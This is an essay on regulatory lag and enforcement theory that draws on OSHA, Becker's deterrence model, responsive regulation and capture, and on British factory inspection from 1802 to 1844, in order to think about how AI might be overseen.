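# Regulatory lag and enforcement: what industrial inspection shows about overseeing AI

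## What regulatory lag is and how to date it

Regulatory lag is the time between the first documented harm from a technology and a rule against it that officials enforce in practice. Studying it means asking how long the harm continues after someone has shown the danger, and what ends it. In utility pricing, the term instead means the delay between a rise in a company's costs and its permission to charge more, as in *Regulatory lag fallacy*, a journal article on utility rates.

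Regulators can take decades to act on a credible warning. In *Late lessons from early warnings*, a 2001 collection of fourteen case studies published by the European Environment Agency, experts on hazards such as asbestos, benzene and radiation dated the first credible scientific warning and the main things that authorities then did or failed to do about it. In many cases the gap was years or decades, and in some it was more than a century. PFAS, a family of persistent industrial chemicals, seem to fit the same pattern. According to Hansen, Bunde and colleagues (2024), in *Late lessons from early warnings on PFAS*, knowledge of their possible toxicity was already emerging several decades ago, but regulators acted only in the last few years. The 2001 collection is good evidence that delays of decades happen but poor evidence of how common they are, because the Agency chose hazards that authorities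 had once wrongly taken to be harmless. Its editors also wanted cases where a government had acted early and needlessly, but found none that they thought suitable.

States have paid inspectors to deal with industrial harms since the British Factory Act of 1833. The bodies that oversee artificial intelligence are only a few years old, so most of the evidence on how they might work has to come from older industries. A general-purpose AI model, such as those behind ChatGPT, the chatbot OpenAI launched in November 2022, can do many kinds of task, and companies can build it into many products. One fault in the model can turn up in every product that relies on it. Frontier developers, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, train the most capable of these models. Most of what an inspector would want to see, including test results and the models themselves, is on these companies' own computers.

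An inspectorate is a public body that checks whether firms obey the law and can act against those that do not. Much of the modern evidence concerns the US federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which sets and enforces workplace safety standards under an Act of 1970. Together with its state partners, OSHA has about 1,850 inspectors for 130 million workers at more than 8 million worksites, according to its *Commonly Used Statistics*.

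### Five dates

A single figure for the lag doesn't show where the time went. In 1948 the economist Milton Friedman, writing about government attempts to steady the economy, divided the delay into three parts: from the need for action to the recognition of that need, from recognition to action, and from action to its effects. For industrial harm, the second part has to be divided again, into the time before a law is passed and the time before it is enforced. A central bank can buy bonds soon after deciding to, but a legislature that bans a dangerous practice may still have to fund inspectors, and years can pass before it does. There are therefore five events to date: the need for action, its recognition, the ban, the start of enforcement, and the effects.

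In an invented case, a solvent for gluing shoe soles comes into use in the 1880s. In 1900 a doctor in a shoemaking town publishes a report on nine gluers who have lost the feeling in their hands. A government committee accepts in 1918 that the solvent is the cause, and in 1926 an Act forbids its use in unventilated rooms but gives nobody the job of checking. In 1938 the legislature funds four inspectors. The number of cases reported by hospitals first falls in 1951.

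| Event | What fixes the date | Invented case |
|---|---|---|
| First documented harm | A dated record by someone placed to know, such as a doctor or an inspector | 1900 |
| Official recognition | A public authority accepts that the technology causes the harm | 1918 |
| First statute | A legislature passes a rule against it | 1926 |
| First paid enforcer with powers | A salaried official who can enter, demand records and start proceedings takes up the post | 1938 |
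| First measured fall in harm | A count of injuries, illnesses or deaths goes down | 1951 |

Regulatory lag as defined runs from the first event, the doctor's report, to the fourth, the first inspector. Here it is 38 years, assuming the four inspectors used their powers once they had them. The gluers' union would get the same figure, but others would count differently. The ministers of 1926 could truthfully say that they had legislated within eight years of learning the cause. A historian of medicine, counting until the disease began to recede, would get 51 years. The union's figure would itself rise to 50 if a private letter of 1888 were found in which a factory's own doctor described the numb hands.

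In real cases, the first date depends on how much proof counts as documentation. The European Environment Agency lists several possible thresholds, from "scientifically based suspicion" up to "beyond reasonable doubt". It dates the first clear warning about asbestos to 1898 and the signal for action on CFCs, the gases that damage the ozone layer, to 1974, though it concedes that some would find earlier missed clues on CFCs. The first date also depends on how one defines the technology. Doctors and others reported injuries from radiation as early as 1896. Britain passed its Nuclear Installations Act, which led to a separate nuclear inspectorate, in 1959, two years after a fire in a reactor at Windscale, as History of Occupational Safety and Health's *Inspectorates* recounts. The lag from harm to statute is therefore 63 years if the hazard is radiation in general, but only two if it is reactors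 and the count starts at the fire.

Recognition is the easiest date for a government to postpone, because it can choose not to look for the danger. British vets identified BSE, the cattle disease, in 1986. The government kept citing a lack of evidence for certain dangers before the relevant research had started. Work on whether cows passed the disease to their calves began in 1989, and experiments on whether it could have come from sheep began in 1996. The European Environment Agency calls this a classic case of reading "no evidence of harm" as "evidence of no harm". A late recognition date may therefore reflect a lack of research rather than a danger that was hard to detect.

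Writers on AI also choose different end dates. *Dynamics of Socio-Institutional Asynchrony in Generative AI* (Kim, 2026) puts the "legislation lag" at about 1.67 years, from the launch of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 to the EU AI Act's entry into force on 1 August 2024. This figure doesn't measure the time from a harm to enforcement, because it starts at a product launch and ends when the Act entered into force. The lag is five years if it is measured from the same launch to December 2027, when the Act's requirements for one large class of high-risk systems start to apply.

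The choice matters because Kim uses the 1.67 years in a simulation. The model puts the midpoint of legal coverage at *L* + *D*/2, where *L* is the wait before the rules start and *D* is the time they take to roll out. Cutting a year from *L* therefore brings the midpoint forward by a year, while cutting a year from *D* brings it forward by six months. Kim reports that starting a year earlier reduces the "social burden" of the gap by 64.2%, while shortening the rollout by a year reduces it by 30.3%. Much of that difference comes from the formula, and Kim warns against treating the percentages as predictions. The model also assumes that coverage rises on the law's timetable, whether or not anyone checks compliance.

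Liu (2026), in *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag*, an article about AI in robots, is stricter about what ends a delay. Liu measures how long deployment and its effects take to become visible, how long institutions take to respond once someone has verified the signal, and how long help takes to reach the people affected. Liu counts a response as beginning when an enforceable obligation changes or a formal regulatory review opens, but not when officials make public statements or hold preliminary consultations. A formal review by itself obliges no firm to do anything, so a definition of regulatory lag that required a change in obligations would count the review as part of the delay.

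### What an inspectorate does

The fourth event, a paid enforcer with powers, needs a closer description because "inspection" can mean many things. The fullest statement of what the job requires is the *Labour Inspection Convention, 1947 (No. 81)*, a treaty of the International Labour Organization (ILO), which sets international labour standards. The steps of inspection follow an order, and a failure in an early step undermines the later ones.

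An inspector first has to find the sites that the law covers and decide which to visit. OSHA gives top priority to imminent danger, then to deaths, which employers must report within 8 hours, and severe injuries, which they must report within 24. It then turns to workers' complaints and referrals from other agencies or the media, and last to inspections it initiates itself in dangerous industries or workplaces. Most of these categories depend on someone alerting the agency. Before a visit, the inspector reads the site's inspection history and works out which standards are likely to apply.

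The inspector then needs information access, which is the legal and practical ability to enter, test, question people and see records. Under the Convention, inspectors may enter a workplace liable to inspection at any hour of the day or night without notice, question the employer or the staff alone, copy the registers that the law requires and take away samples for analysis. They must also keep the source of a complaint secret and not let the employer know that a complaint prompted the visit. Access is a little weaker in the United States, where OSHA normally gives no warning but an employer can insist that the officer come back with a warrant.

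An enforceable rule is a legal duty specific enough to check, with someone empowered to check it and a penalty for breach. The rule OSHA cited most often in fiscal year 2024 covers fall protection in construction, and an officer can see whether a roof edge has a rail. If the only duty were to "act responsibly", the officer might be unable to establish a breach. Inspectors also find dangers that no rule covers, and under the Convention, they must report these to the authorities. The asbestos warning of 1898, written by the factory inspector Lucy Deane, came about in much this way. An inspectorate that enforces existing rules can therefore be the first to document a harm that calls for a new one.

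If inspectors find something wrong, they next order the employer to fix it. The ILO's *Guidelines on general principles of labour inspection* (2022) describe two kinds of order and say inspectors should be able to issue both without going to court. An improvement notice sets a deadline for a change. A prohibition notice is for cases of imminent danger and takes effect at once. An appeal should not normally suspend it, since workers would then stay in danger during the appeal. Inspectors then make a follow-up visit to check whether the employer has complied.

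An inspector can issue a notice to get a hazard removed and, at the same time, impose a sanction to punish the breach. The Convention calls for penalties that are adequate and "effectively enforced". Under the Guidelines, this means governments should raise fines with inflation and actually collect them. OSHA describes its main goal as correcting hazards, not issuing citations or collecting penalties, and it reduces fines for small employers and those who act in good faith. An employer who disagrees with a citation has 15 working days to contest it before an independent commission.

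Many public bodies carry out part of this sequence. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute do skilled work evaluating AI models. But as *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) notes, they cannot attach conditions to a system's deployment or order a recall, so their founding does not count as the fourth event.

### From statute to changed behaviour

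North Carolina illustrates the difference between a rule on paper and a rule with an enforcer. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026) sorts the AI harms in the state's policy documents by the legal status of the remedy on 8 September 2026. Felony offences for AI-generated sexual images of minors were in effect. A duty on developers to report safety incidents to the attorney general within 72 hours was still a bill. The principle that AI should make no final decision about someone's benefits appeared in an advisory roadmap, with no route for a complaint. Only the felony law was a statute, though all three could fairly be described as North Carolina's response to AI. Prosecutors may bring charges under a law that is in effect, but that status doesn't show whether they ever have.

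Even with an enforcer in place, little may change, because there may be too few inspectors to visit many sites or the fines may cost less than the repairs. The ILO also warns that the effect of inspectors' binding measures depends largely on how judges treat the cases that reach them. The fall in harm therefore needs to be dated separately.

Deaths at work in the United States fell from about 38 a day in 1970 to 15 a day in 2023, and recorded injuries and illnesses fell from 10.9 per 100 workers in 1972 to 2.4 in 2023. The Act that OSHA enforces took effect in April 1971, so the timing is consistent with OSHA having contributed to the fall. Mondaq's *OSHA Changes Over the Past Half Century*, an article on a legal news site, calls OSHA's standards the leading force in preventing such deaths and accidents. OSHA itself shares the credit with employers, unions, safety professionals and advocates.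 Better machinery and workers leaving dangerous trades could also have contributed, and a national total cannot separate these causes. To separate them, researchers have to compare firms that inspectors visited with similar firms that they did not.

Harm can also decline so long after a rule begins that the link between them is hard to see. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) makes this argument about AI, because firms adapt to regulation and the largest effects may come long after a rule begins. With asbestos, the delay occurs because the cancers appear decades after exposure to the dust. When Britain and then the European Union decided on their bans at the end of the 1990s, exposure that had already happened was still expected to cause 250,000 to 400,000 asbestos cancers in western Europe over the following 35 years. During those years, a high death count is almost no evidence of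 whether inspectors are doing their job, and anyone who wants to know has to measure something that changes sooner, such as the dust in the air.

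## Theory of why rules come late and when firms obey them

Theories of regulatory lag mostly concern the years before a statute, when people know or suspect a harm but nobody acts. Theories of enforcement concern how managers decide whether to follow a rule already in force.

### Why rules come late

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British researcher David Collingridge argued that a society can easily change a technology only while it is new, when nobody knows enough about its harms to justify interfering. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, Genus and Stirling's 2018 review of his work, quotes his conclusion that once the harms are apparent, "control has become costly and slow". One of his examples was the car, whose design and use people could still have changed without much trouble in 1908, when they couldn't have predicted the air pollution.

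Control becomes costly because other things come to depend on the technology, a process Collingridge called entrenchment. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, describes the political side of this process, in which people and institutions adjust to the technology and those with an interest in keeping it then obstruct control. In the invented case of the shoe solvent, the factories of 1918 would have had machines, suppliers and trained gluers that all depended on the solvent.

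Collingridge thought control was still possible. He advised keeping several technical options open and preferring those with low fixed costs, so that a mistake would be cheap to undo. He expected the most trouble from technologies with long lead times, large units, heavy capital costs and specialised infrastructure, such as nuclear power.

The two halves of Collingridge's dilemma, ignorance and entrenchment, explain different periods. Most of the ignorance comes before the first documented harm, so entrenchment has to explain most of the lag. If a legislature quickly and cheaply controlled a technology on which a whole industry relied, that would count against entrenchment. A long delay despite strong early evidence and few users would count against the dilemma as a whole. Asbestos is a difficult case for the ignorance half because Lucy Deane warned about it in 1898, about a century before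 the British ban. A defender could reply that her report wasn't enough to "warrant" control. But that reply would work for any case unless the defender says in advance how much knowledge would have been enough.

Another explanation is that technology changes faster than law can. Marchant, Allenby and Herkert (2011) call this the pacing problem in *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight*, a collection of essays. Marchant argues that computing power has grown exponentially while legislatures, agencies and courts have become slower in recent decades. On this account, lawmakers may know about the harm and even pass a rule, but the rule is out of date by the time officials apply it. In one of his examples, the US Congress tied clean-air requirements to an ozone standard without allowing for changes in it, although the same statute required the Environmental Protection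 Agency to update the standard periodically.

Marchant's remedies include laws that expire unless renewed and broad principles in place of detailed rules. Principles go out of date more slowly, but Carter and Marchant concede in a chapter that principles can leave firms uncertain of their duties and that the regulator needs more information and cooperation from firms to oversee them. A legislature that uses principles to keep its law up to date may therefore make the law harder to enforce.

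A long lag doesn't require rapid technological change, though rapid change may lengthen the lag. Asbestos had a long lag even though its dust was much the same hazard in 1998 as in 1898. To test whether speed is the main cause of delay, researchers would need to date many technologies in the same way and check whether the lag rises with the rate of change. If lags for software turned out no longer than lags for minerals, that would be evidence against the pacing problem as the main explanation.

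Neither entrenchment nor speed explains why a legislature acts after thirty years of doing nothing. A common explanation is that legislatures respond to disasters rather than to the total amount of harm. A hundred workers killed in one explosion will make national news, but a hundred who die one at a time in different towns may never do so. This makes economic sense. Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that voters have little incentive to learn about policy proposals, while firms with large stakes have every reason to organise. A disaster informs all voters at once, without any effort on their part.

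The Windscale fire and the Act that followed two years later fit this claim, but such pairs are weak evidence. If disasters happen at random, on average once every two years, a law passed on any date has a 63% chance of following one within two years. Researchers also have to count the disasters that no law followed. The claim would fail if legislatures were no more likely to act just after a disaster than at other times, or if they regularly acted on a slow rise in scattered deaths. It also implies that rules on diseases that kill slowly should take longest to arrive, because these diseases seldom produce a disaster.

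### The expected penalty

Once a rule has an enforcer, the usual starting point is a model that the economist Gary Becker published in 1968. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, a reprint of that article, assumes that people commit an offence if they expect to gain more from it than from the best alternative use of their time and resources. For a firm that cares only about average profit, this reduces to a short condition. The firm complies if

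*S* < *p* × *q* × *F*,

where *S* is the saving from breach, *p* the chance of detection, *q* the chance of a sanction once detected, and *F* the penalty. The right-hand side is the expected penalty. Becker used a single probability of conviction, which equals *p* × *q* here. Separating the two shows whether the weakness lies with the inspectors or with the courts.

A hypothetical mill saves £100 a year by leaving its machinery unfenced. Each year, an inspector has a 10% chance of detecting the breach. If the breach is detected, a magistrate has a 75% chance of imposing the £5 fine. The expected penalty is 0.1 × 0.75 × £5, or about £0.38 a year. For the mill to comply, the fine would have to exceed £100 ÷ 0.075, or about £1,333.

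| Change to the mill's situation | Expected penalty | Mill complies? |
|---|---|---|
| None | £0.38 | No |
| Detection doubles, to 20% | £0.75 | No |
| Inspectors detect every breach | £3.75 | No |
| Magistrates fine every detected breach | £0.50 | No |
| The fine rises to £500 | £37.50 | No |
| The fine rises to £500 and detection to 30% | £112.50 | Yes |
| The fine rises to £1,400 | £105.00 | Yes |

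With a £5 fine, no number of inspectors can make this mill comply, because even certain detection and punishment would cost it only £5. Waiting for the mill to be caught would not help either. Over ten years the chance of at least one detection is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%, but by then the mill has saved £1,000 and its expected fines total £3.75. The mill might comply if fencing became very cheap, since a saving of £0.30 would be less than the expected fine. The large maximum fines in AI laws are likewise only one term in this formula, *F*.

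The table makes a high fine look like the cheap solution, since a legislature can raise *F* without hiring anyone. Becker concluded that, for offenders who are indifferent to risk, the state should push the chance of conviction towards zero and raise the punishment to match. But he also noted that judges and juries may be unwilling to convict when punishments are very high. If magistrates thought £1,400 was far too high for an unfenced wheel and *q* fell to 5%, the expected penalty would be only £7. A small mill might also be unable to pay the fine. Stigler (1974), in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, adds that penalties have to rise with the seriousness of the offence. A thief who will lose a hand for taking five dollars may as well take $5,000, and a mill that faces ruin for a missing guard has no further reason to keep its boiler safe.

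In Becker's model, deterrence also depends on attitudes to risk. People who dislike risk respond more to a rise in the penalty than to an equal percentage rise in the chance of conviction, while people who enjoy risk respond more to the chance of conviction. Becker cites studies of seven American felonies in which the chance of conviction usually had the larger effect. Because those studies covered crimes such as burglary and car theft rather than offences by mill companies, they are a poor guide to how an inspectorate should divide its budget.

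Becker was also willing to let some breaches continue. When the punishment is a fine, he wanted offenders to pay for the harm they do and the cost of catching them. Suppose the mill's breach saves it £100 and does £40 of injury to its workers. Ignoring enforcement costs, a fine of £533 would make the expected penalty £40, and the mill would keep breaking the rule. Becker's reasoning accepts this because the mill gains more than the workers lose. Stigler objected to counting the offender's gain at all, asking what evidence there was that society values the pleasure someone gets from arson. An inspectorate whose job is to enforce a ban needs the £1,333 fine, which raises the expected penalty to the £100 the mill saves.

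### What the inspector cannot see

The firm has a good deal of control over *p*, which the formula treats as a number the state chooses. To detect a breach, an inspector must visit and then recognise it. The mill's 10% might combine a 20% chance of a visit with a 50% chance that the inspector notices the missing guard. If the gatekeeper can delay her while someone puts the guard back, so that she notices the breach on only one visit in ten, *p* falls to 2% and the expected penalty to less than £0.08. A higher fine makes such tricks more worthwhile, so raising *F* can lower *p*.

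The firm's advantage is greater when the danger is invisible or in dispute. According to Genus and Stirling, Collingridge worried that some interested parties can spend more on experts than others, that official secrecy can protect important facts from criticism, and that a few scientists can dominate a field. The leading authority on environmental lead in the 1930s, for instance, produced findings that led to a mistaken limit for safe exposure, so an inspector who enforced that limit perfectly would have passed workplaces that were poisoning people.

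This also makes inspection records hard to interpret. A year with few recorded breaches may mean that firms obeyed the rules or hid their breaches well, and the formula can't distinguish the two.

### Firms that comply anyway

Many firms seem to obey even when the formula implies that they wouldn't. In 1988 the economist Winston Harrington described this puzzle in American pollution control. Inspectors seldom came and most states rarely fined the violators they found, yet plants appeared to comply much of the time. Some plants may have hidden violations, since inspectors can miss a lot, but few people who study enforcement think concealment is the whole explanation.

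If the invented mill fences its machinery despite an expected penalty of £0.38, either the saving is smaller than it looks or something else worth nearly £100 a year favours compliance. The owner may greatly overestimate the chance of a visit. Skilled workers may refuse to work near unfenced machinery, or an accident may stop production for a week. The owner may also think that people ought to obey the law. Becker allowed for this last possibility by including "law-abidingness" in a catch-all term for every influence other than conviction and punishment. The mill's compliance is therefore consistent with his general model, but the short formula is incomplete. However, a catch-all term can be used to explain any behaviour until someone measures what is in it.

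John Braithwaite, an Australian criminologist, based a theory on companies' mixed motives. *Convergence in Models of Regulatory Strategy*, a paper he gave in 1989, starts from the premise that most companies obey most of the time "simply because it is the law", while some obey only when it pays. Persuasion alone invites the second group to cheat, and constant punishment alienates the first. Punishment is also slow and expensive, and Braithwaite observed that a very punitive mining inspectorate will spend more time in court than in mines.

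Braithwaite's answer, developed with Ian Ayres in *Responsive Regulation* (1992), is an enforcement pyramid. The inspector begins with persuasion. If the firm doesn't comply, the regulator escalates to a warning letter, then a civil penalty, criminal prosecution, a shutdown or licence suspension, and finally loss of the licence. A firm that starts to cooperate gets gentler treatment again. Braithwaite drew support from the political scientist John Scholz, who had modelled enforcement as a repeated game in which both sides do better by cooperating but each is tempted to cheat. In many such games a good strategy is tit-for-tat, which means cooperating until the other side cheats, retaliating, and then forgiving.

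The intermediate steps matter because firms doubt that a regulator will use a drastic sanction if it has no milder ones. A broadcasting regulator whose only real power is to take a television station off the air can't use it for an ordinary breach, and the station knows this. Braithwaite suggested that having severe powers in reserve could still help regulators resolve most cases with the mildest measures. In a study of 96 Australian regulators, he and his colleagues found a group that had enormous powers and hardly ever used them. He conceded that the data couldn't show whether these agencies were more effective than others. A regulator might leave its powers unused because firms already fear it enough to comply, or because it is timid.

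Forgiveness also weakens deterrence when detection is rare. Suppose the mill knows that its first detected breach will bring only a warning. At a 10% chance of detection a year, it can expect to wait ten years for that warning and save about £1,000 in the meantime, then fence the machinery and pay no fine. The pyramid gives the mill a strong reason not to defy an inspector who has already caught it and will come back, but gives a purely calculating mill no reason to comply before it is caught. Baldwin and Black (2008) point out in *Really responsive regulation* that there are extensive studies of what inspectors do on site, but that regulators also have trouble detecting breaches and moving staff to where they are needed.

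### Capture

All of this assumes that the regulator wants firms to comply. Stigler, in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), argued that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and operates mainly for its benefit. An industry can use the state's coercive power to obtain subsidies, keep out rivals, hamper substitute products or fix prices. Few voters fight these favours because each loses only a little from them. This is the classic theory of regulatory capture, though the article doesn't use that phrase.

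His main evidence was the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. States allowed heavier trucks where farmers owned more of them, and where railway hauls were longer, so that trucks competed less with trains. Carrigan and Coglianese note that the second pattern could have another explanation, since thinly populated states would have long railway hauls and heavy trucks would endanger fewer people there. But that doesn't easily explain the limits in Texas and Louisiana, which were 7,000 pounds for a truck serving two or more railway stations and 14,000 for one serving a single station. Those limits seem to have protected only the railways.

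The theory did badly as a general law. Within a few years of Stigler's article, the United States deregulated airlines and trucking, removing the barriers to entry he had described, and adopted extensive environmental and consumer rules that industry opposed. A narrower version holds up better. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), a blog post on a later essay by the economist Sam Peltzman, gives the example of drug approval, which may protect patients while imposing costs that large firms can bear more easily than small ones. A captured regulator might therefore be strict, and an industry leader's support for a rule is poor evidence of whether the rule protects the public.

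Capture can also work through the budget. Stigler observed that firms may lobby to limit a regulator's funds or burden it with costly procedures. Either would lower *p* without changing the statute. But he also gave an innocent explanation, that legislators may find it easier to cut enforcement than to repeal a law if the public doesn't regard the offence as serious. The invented solvent Act of 1926, which had no inspectors, would fit both explanations. To choose between them, a historian would need to know who had asked for the inspectors to be left out.

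### Where the theories need numbers

The theories disagree even about whether some changes increase or reduce compliance. A higher fine should deter a calculating firm, but it may also make magistrates reluctant to convict, give firms more reason to hide breaches, and antagonise managers who had been obeying out of duty. The algebra doesn't determine the size of these effects, so a higher fine could raise or lower compliance overall.

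The formula also leaves out the effect of one firm's fine on other firms. Firms respond to the chance of detection they perceive, which may be far from the true one. If inspectors doubled their visits and nobody noticed, the mill's behaviour wouldn't change. But a single prosecution that frightened every mill in the valley would be worth many times the fine. This effect on other firms is called general deterrence, and its size depends on what their owners hear and believe.

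The effects of inspections are hard to measure because inspectors mostly go where someone has died or complained. The firms they visit therefore tend to look more dangerous than the firms they don't visit, even if every visit improves safety.

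## The record of British factory inspection, 1802 to 1878

Britain had limited children's work in textile mills for thirty-one years before it paid anyone to inspect the mills. This allows a rough comparison of the same industry with and without an inspectorate, though the industry was also changing quickly for other reasons.

### Laws without inspectors

In 1784 a fever broke out at a cotton works in Radcliffe, near Manchester, and the county magistrates asked doctors to investigate. *A History of Factory Legislation* (Hutchins and Harrison, 1911) reports that the doctors couldn't establish how the fever had started, but they thought that crowding and long hours had made it worse. They asked for a longer midday break and an earlier finish, above all for children under 14. The magistrates then resolved to stop approving the apprenticeship of pauper children to mills that worked them at night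 or for more than ten hours a day. This seems to have been the first attempt by any public body to limit children's hours. The magistrates could withhold new apprentices from a mill, but the resolution didn't appoint anyone to check how long existing apprentices worked.

Parliament first acted in 1802, with the Health and Morals of Apprentices Act. Its sponsor, the MP and mill owner Sir Robert Peel, said that his own factories were grossly mismanaged and that he had no time to put them right. The Act limited apprentices in cotton and woollen mills to twelve hours' work a day and phased out their night work. Local magistrates, called justices of the peace, had to appoint two unpaid visitors to the mills, one of them a clergyman, and could fine an offender £2 to £5.

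Many counties appointed visitors at first, but Innes recounts in *Origins of the Factory Acts* that appointments then declined and the visitors rarely reported. Owners increasingly failed to register their mills with the magistrates, and Peel was one of the few who kept registering his. Some visits were amateurish. One justice reported sixteen apprentices in a bedroom he thought fit for eight, apparently without measuring it.

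Meanwhile the industry moved away from the labour that the Act covered. Early mills stood beside rural streams, where workers were scarce and owners relied on pauper apprentices. As steam power spread, owners could build in towns and hire children who lived with their parents, and the Act set no limit on those children's hours. Parliament could have avoided this apparent case of the pacing problem. One MP had proposed in 1802 to cover everyone in every factory, and his opponents replied that the bill concerned only apprentices.

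By 1815 Robert Owen, a reformer who ran a large cotton mill, was promoting a bill that would have covered all textile mills, set a minimum age of ten and created paid, qualified inspectors. After four years of argument and inquiry, Parliament passed a much weaker Act in 1819. It applied only to cotton mills, set the minimum age at nine, let children under 16 work twelve hours a day, and again left enforcement to the justices. By 1825, when the MP John Cam Hobhouse brought in an amending bill, there had reportedly been only two prosecutions. Two of the Manchester doctors had recommended strict inspection as early as the 1790s, so the delay in appointing inspectors wasn't because nobody had thought of them.

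The amending Acts of 1825 and 1831 strengthened some parts of the law and weakened others. Mill owners and their fathers and sons could no longer hear factory cases as justices, and from 1831 neither could their brothers. If a mill's machines had run at night, the owner now had to prove that nobody under age had been at work. But owners could escape blame for employing a child under nine if a parent had declared the child to be older, and the time limit for complaints fell from three months to two months and then to three weeks. The limits on hours were mild. The customary day in Manchester was fourteen hours, including meals, according to an anonymous survey of 1825, and the Act of that year reduced it to thirteen and a half for workers under 16.

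In 1833 a royal commission found the existing law "almost entirely inoperative". One reason was the justices' ties to the owners. Another was that outsiders had no right to enter a mill, so evidence of a breach had to come from the people who worked there. An informer could receive £5 to £10, half the fine, a large sum for a mill hand. But witnesses told a select committee in 1832 that nobody who gave evidence against an employer could find work again in the district.

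Many adult workers also had reasons to keep quiet. Spinners hired children, called piecers, to help at the machines, and a spinner who sent his piecers home on time would produce less. In seventy Lancashire mills, about half of the workers under 18 worked for another worker rather than directly for the owner, so anyone who reported such a mill might be reporting a neighbour. Fines were so rare that an offender could easily cover one from the profits of unreported breaches.

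Manchester seems to have been an exception. One witness said that nearly all its mills obeyed the law, while mills eight or ten miles away openly broke it. Supporters of the law had formed an association to prosecute offenders, and a Manchester meeting in 1832 heard that nobody would have obeyed the law without the association. The statute and the fines were the same inside and outside the town, which suggests that a willing prosecutor mattered. But Manchester's mills were probably also more exposed to public view, so the association may not fully explain the difference.

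Some reformers wanted harsher punishments. Lord Ashley, who led the campaign in Parliament, proposed doubling the fine for a second offence, trebling it for a third and adding a prison term. Richard Oastler, a campaigner in Yorkshire, suggested flogging and the pillory. These penalties would still have depended on workers coming forward. The royal commission recommended government inspectors instead, mainly because manufacturers who wanted other mills to keep the same hours as their own urged it to.

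### The powers of 1833

The Factories Act 1833 covered most textile mills that used steam or water power. It banned the employment of children under nine, except in silk mills, and limited those under 13 to nine hours a day and 48 a week, a limit phased in by 1836. Those aged 13 to 17 could work up to twelve hours a day but not at night.

The regulatory lag was 49 years, from the doctors' report of 1784 to the appointment of the first inspectors in 1833, and 31 of those years came after the first statute. The inspectors seem to have enforced little before 1835 or 1836, so a stricter reading of "enforced in practice" would add two or three years.

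The Act created four inspectors for the whole United Kingdom. They could enter any mill at work, by day or night, question anyone there on oath, and commit an unwilling witness to prison. They could also order owners to keep registers and send in information. The same inspector could make regulations binding on the mills, discover a breach, and try and convict the offender himself, with no appeal except in cases of forgery.

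Estimates of how many mills the Act covered range from about 3,000 to about 4,000, perhaps because they refer to different years in a fast-growing industry. Each of the four inspectors therefore had about 750 to 1,000 mills on average. Leonard Horner, a geologist and the best known of the four, moved from the Scottish district to Lancashire in 1836. Cawood (2020), in *Corruption and the Public Service Ethos in Mid-Victorian Administration*, reports that Horner inspected 596 mills in his first five weeks there and started proceedings against 114 owners. That is about twenty mills per working day, so the visits must have been short even if his assistants made many of them.

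Only these assistants, called superintendents, could visit mills often, and Horner had five by the end of 1836. But the Act, which let them into the schoolroom and the counting-house, barred them from the rooms used for manufacturing, so most of the inspection staff had no right to see the children at work.

The fines were also weak compared with the powers. The fine for a breach was between £1 and £20, but the court could go below £1 or impose no fine if the breach was neither wilful nor grossly negligent. An owner could receive only one fine a day for each type of offence, however many children were involved. An owner who overworked fifty children in one day risked at most £20, or 8 shillings a child, and the £1 minimum came to less than fivepence a child. Repeated breaches before the written notice of a complaint could bring only one penalty. The maximum fine for obstructing an inspector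 was £10, half the maximum for a breach, so an owner with something serious to hide might do better by keeping the inspector out.

The Act also repealed the Act of 1831, which had banned mill owners from hearing factory cases as justices. It included no similar ban, probably by oversight.

### False ages and shifting hours

A child's age was hard to check because England had no general register of births until 1837. The Act relied instead on a surgeon's certificate that a child had the strength and appearance of a nine-year-old. Hutchins and Harrison report that dentists and cow-doctors signed certificates, and that many of the regular surgeons depended on mill owners and workers for their practice. They also describe older children getting certificates from the surgeon for younger ones to take to the mill, and a boy in Glasgow who went from doctor to doctor collecting certificates to sell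 for a shilling or two.

The surgeons were early third-party auditors, private checkers who report on a firm's compliance and whom the firm often chooses and pays. Robert Rickards, the first inspector for the Manchester district, dealt with this problem by accepting certificates only from surgeons he had picked himself. The Home Secretary at first refused to support him but later gave way, and the other inspectors adopted the practice. The Manchester surgeons were also advised to keep duplicate certificates and compare them with the children they found at work.

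Inspectors had similar trouble with the schooling that the Act required for younger children. Horner once received a school certificate that the teacher had signed with a mark because he couldn't write. The teacher also couldn't read the certificate aloud when Horner asked him to. In another mill, Horner found the school in the coal-hole, where the stoker heard lessons when he wasn't feeding the engine fire.

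Working hours caused more lasting trouble. A mill could employ young people at any time between 5.30 in the morning and 8.30 at night, so long as each of them worked no more than twelve hours. Under the relay system, an owner could keep the machines running for the full fifteen hours by staggering the young workers' breaks. If an inspector found a girl at her machine at eight in the evening, the owner could say that she had started late or rested in the afternoon, and the inspector would have had to watch her all day to disprove it. The system therefore hid work beyond the twelve-hour limit.

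Horner told a select committee in 1840 that the twelve-hour limit for young people was probably effective in nine mills out of ten. He might have overrated his own work, and relays made breaches easy to miss. But he argued, plausibly, that owners kept at least to the evening limit because their competitors could see the lights in the windows. Competitors could not see whether a ten-year-old inside had worked eight hours or twelve, and Horner thought the children's limit much harder to enforce.

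The Factory Act of 1844, which Horner drafted, removed many of these weaknesses. It also brought women under the same limits as young people and required owners to fence dangerous machinery.

| Weakness under the 1833 Act | Change in 1844 |
|---|---|
| Superintendents couldn't enter the manufacturing rooms | As "sub-inspectors", they could enter and inspect the factory |
| Owners could stagger starting times and meals | The legal day ran from the moment the first protected worker started, by a public clock, and women and young people ate at the same time |
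| Children's hours could fall at any time of day | Children worked half the day and could attend school in the other half |
| Any surgeon could certify a child's age | Inspectors appointed the surgeons |
| Mill owners could judge factory cases | The Act excluded owners and their fathers, sons and brothers, and required two magistrates |
| Complainants had 14 days to act | They had two months |

The new definition of the working day made a breach much easier to prove. If the first young person in a mill started at six in the morning, all the protected workers had to finish by half past seven in the evening, allowing an hour and a half for meals. If an inspector found one of them at a machine at eight, the time alone proved the breach. The *Factories Act 1844* also treated hiding a child from an inspector, or knowingly delaying his entry, as wilful obstruction.

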